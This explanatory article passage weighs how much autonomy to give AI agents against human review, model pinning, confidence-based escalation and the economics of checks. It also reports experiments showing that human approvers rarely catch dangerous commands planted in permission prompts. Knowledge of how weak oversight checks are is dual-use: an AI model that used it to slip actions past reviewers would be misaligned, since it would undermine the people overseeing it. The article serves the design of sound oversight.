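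An agent also has to be more reliable when no one reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs on its own. If a reviewer catches 70% of the assistant's errors, 3% of its tasks still go wrong. Without the reviewer, the agent would have to succeed on 97% of tasks to reach the same error rate.

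Developers who give agents more autonomy don't seem to compensate with other precautions. Wu and colleagues found that these developers also tended to approve actions without looking closely, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

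Faros recommends that people concentrate their code review on high-risk changes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests a similar approach to autonomy, restricting an agent's freedom on high-risk tasks and allowing it more independence on routine work. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

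### Speed and cost against repeated checks

A second attempt or a separate check can catch errors, but it takes time and computing power. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* describes a feature in which a separate grader compares an agent's work with written criteria and sends it back until it passes. In the company's internal tests, this raised success on the hardest problems by up to ten percentage points. But each rejected attempt adds more time and computing, and the grader can only enforce what the criteria mention.

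Whether the delay matters depends on the job. One team that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. A few extra minutes of checking matter little there, because a person takes much longer to do the same work. In the survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond.

Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed their agents to respond immediately, as a voice agent must during a phone call. One team saved time by preparing a database of common requests and the right actions for each. When a new request resembles a stored one, the agent uses the prepared actions instead of working them out again. This is fast and consistent, but a customer whose request only looks like a common one may get the wrong action.

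Anthropic made a similar choice when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, then reversed it after users complained. A team can check expensive or unusual requests twice and the rest once, rather than use one setting for everything.

### Variety against consistency

A fixed workflow makes an agent easier to predict and review. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, so a reviewer knows where to find each part of its reasoning. But the agent can't change the order when an unusual case requires it.

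Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent updates old programs to run on a newer version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It can try several approaches in a sandbox, but its result can leave only after passing automated tests. The team therefore benefits from varied attempts while holding every result to the same standard.

This works because a team can test code quickly. An insurer may not learn that its agent made a bad recommendation until a patient's treatment has been delayed, so it has more reason to control how the agent reaches its answer.

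### The newest model against a pinned version

*Pinning* a model means using one exact version until the team decides to change it. The main advantage is that earlier test results still apply to the model in use. A newer version may do better on average but respond wrongly to a prompt that engineers wrote around the old version's behavior. One surveyed team, which builds a software development agent, keeps old models running beside new ones because upgrades can break its workflows.

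Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without training them further. Interviewed teams said that extra training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. They gave up a possible gain in performance to make upgrades easier.

A team that pins a model misses improvements, has to maintain an older system, and may have to switch models in a hurry when the provider retires the pinned one. The rest of the product can also still change, so pinning would not have protected users from the faults in Claude's serving software, for example.

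Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied how quickly test results go out of date, using human reviewers' scores for 2,611 interviews that a voice-and-video agent conducted. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, they found that the agent's reliability rose between March and August 2026 but also shifted between recorded releases. They estimate that after about five weeks, these unexplained shifts create as much uncertainty as the largest change they saw from a release. The estimate is imprecise and comes from one product, so five weeks isn't a general limit. The result suggests that a team should retest even when it has recorded no changes.

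The refund shop could test a new model without letting it issue refunds. It would send each request to both the new model and the pinned version, issue refunds based only on the pinned version's decisions, and compare the two sets of decisions. If the decisions differed on 30 of 1,000 requests, employees could review those 30 before deciding whether to switch. They should also review a few requests where the decisions matched, since both models can make the same mistake.

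### Answering against abstaining

An agent that passes difficult cases to a person makes fewer mistakes but also completes less work. The insurance team and a team that supports cloud engineers use a second model to score confidence in each response. Low-scoring cases go to experts, who also check a random sample of high-scoring ones.

The random sample shows whether the agent's high-confidence answers are still correct. If the experts saw only cases the agent was unsure about, they would not find out that it had become confidently wrong about a new type of insurance policy.

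### When review pays for itself

Whether an extra check is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how much harm it prevents. Review pays when:

chance of error × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake on 2% of large orders, a reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes, each mistake costs $500, and each review costs $5. The expected benefit of a review is 0.02 × 0.70 × $500, or $7, so it pays. If a better model halves the error rate, the benefit falls to $3.50 and the same review loses money. For decisions where a mistake costs $50,000, review pays with either model:

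| Error rate | Benefit if a mistake costs $500 | Benefit if a mistake costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7 | $700 |
| 1% | $3.50 | $350 |

A more capable model can therefore replace some human review, but it mostly changes which decisions people should review. If the shop loses the full amount of each wrong refund, it should review refunds above about $357 with the old model and above about $714 with the new one. For the $50,000 decisions, review would cost more than it saves only if the agent made fewer than one mistake in 7,000.

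That threshold can move back if the shop trusts the better model with refunds twice as large, because the loss per error doubles to $1,000 and the benefit of review returns to $7. Recovering half of every wrong payment would also reduce the need for review as much as halving the error rate.

Confidence scores can help a shop choose which requests to review. Suppose 1,000 requests contain 20 mistakes, and 12 of those are among the 100 requests with the lowest confidence. Reviewing one of those 100 saves an average of $42, while reviewing one of the other 900 saves only about $3, less than the $5 a review costs. Reviewing only the 100 saves $4,200 and costs $500, for a net gain of $3,700. Reviewing everything saves $7,000 but costs $5,000, so the net gain falls to $2,000. The Princeton study found that many agents' confidence scores distinguish poorly between right and wrong answers, so a real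 shop might gain less from selective review.

The share of errors caught is the hardest number to obtain. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of approvals and rejections doesn't show whether a reviewer examined the work before approving it. Anthropic measured the share by replacing one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught the command only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check caught 89% of the same commands.

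At a catch rate of 13.6%, the benefit in the $500 example would be $1.36, far less than the review costs. Human approval also added little to the automated check in the experiment. The check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers had caught only six of those. Even with a 2% error rate and a loss of $50,000, the testers' extra catches would be worth only about $5.70 per review.

These figures come from a company promoting its own feature, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The figures also describe quick permission prompts, which are a poor form of review. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of such prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Examining one plan may prevent more harm than clicking through 50 commands.

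Like the harm formula, the rule uses averages, so a small company that could not survive a single $50,000 mistake should review decisions that risk one, even when the average benefit of review is slightly below its cost. The rule also leaves out the delay that review causes and the good work that reviewers wrongly reject.

### Whether constraints become obsolete

Teams have a good practical reason to constrain their agents heavily, because they can release a useful product now without waiting for a model that never makes serious mistakes. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate part of the design, not only as a temporary fix. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough testing is too expensive for most companies. It also argues that checking finished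 output doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while the agents work.

Others argue that such limits waste models' abilities. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic believes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although they may have been more productive to begin with.

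There is also evidence that some engineering around models goes out of date. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, which become wrong as it improves. O'Reilly's *stop overengineering your agent harness* gives an example. Developers first had models summarise conversations that grew too long, then preferred to hand the work to a fresh session, and have now returned to summaries because stronger models write better ones. A team that had built an elaborate system for handing over work might now be maintaining something it no longer needs.

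This argument is strongest for constraints that make up for a model's lack of skill, such as splitting a task into tiny steps because the model used to lose track, and much weaker for limits on damage, such as narrow permissions, which don't interfere with an agent's proper work. Auto mode supports this distinction, because Anthropic replaced the user's approval with a different control rather than simply trusting the model. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

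The evidence for an overhang is also limited. Anthropic compares Claude Code's runs of under an hour with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That success rate is far too low for an agent working alone on anything important, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two measurements aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy. Many wanted more reliable agents, but more than half of the answers were requests for controls that would give agents clear limits, make their actions visible or make their effects reversible.

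### Deciding when to loosen control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, but it is hard to decide what counts as a demonstration. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's proposal to let an agent perform a type of action on its own once people approve about 95% of its requests without changes. Irreversible actions would always require approval. The practitioner did not derive the 95% threshold from data.

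Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so on average the agent would already pass this test. Yet the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The refund shop could get better evidence by planting wrong refunds among the approval requests, with payment turned off, as a software team can plant bugs for its reviewers. If employees approve nearly all of the wrong refunds, the shop should replace the approval step with a better check before it gives the agent more freedom.
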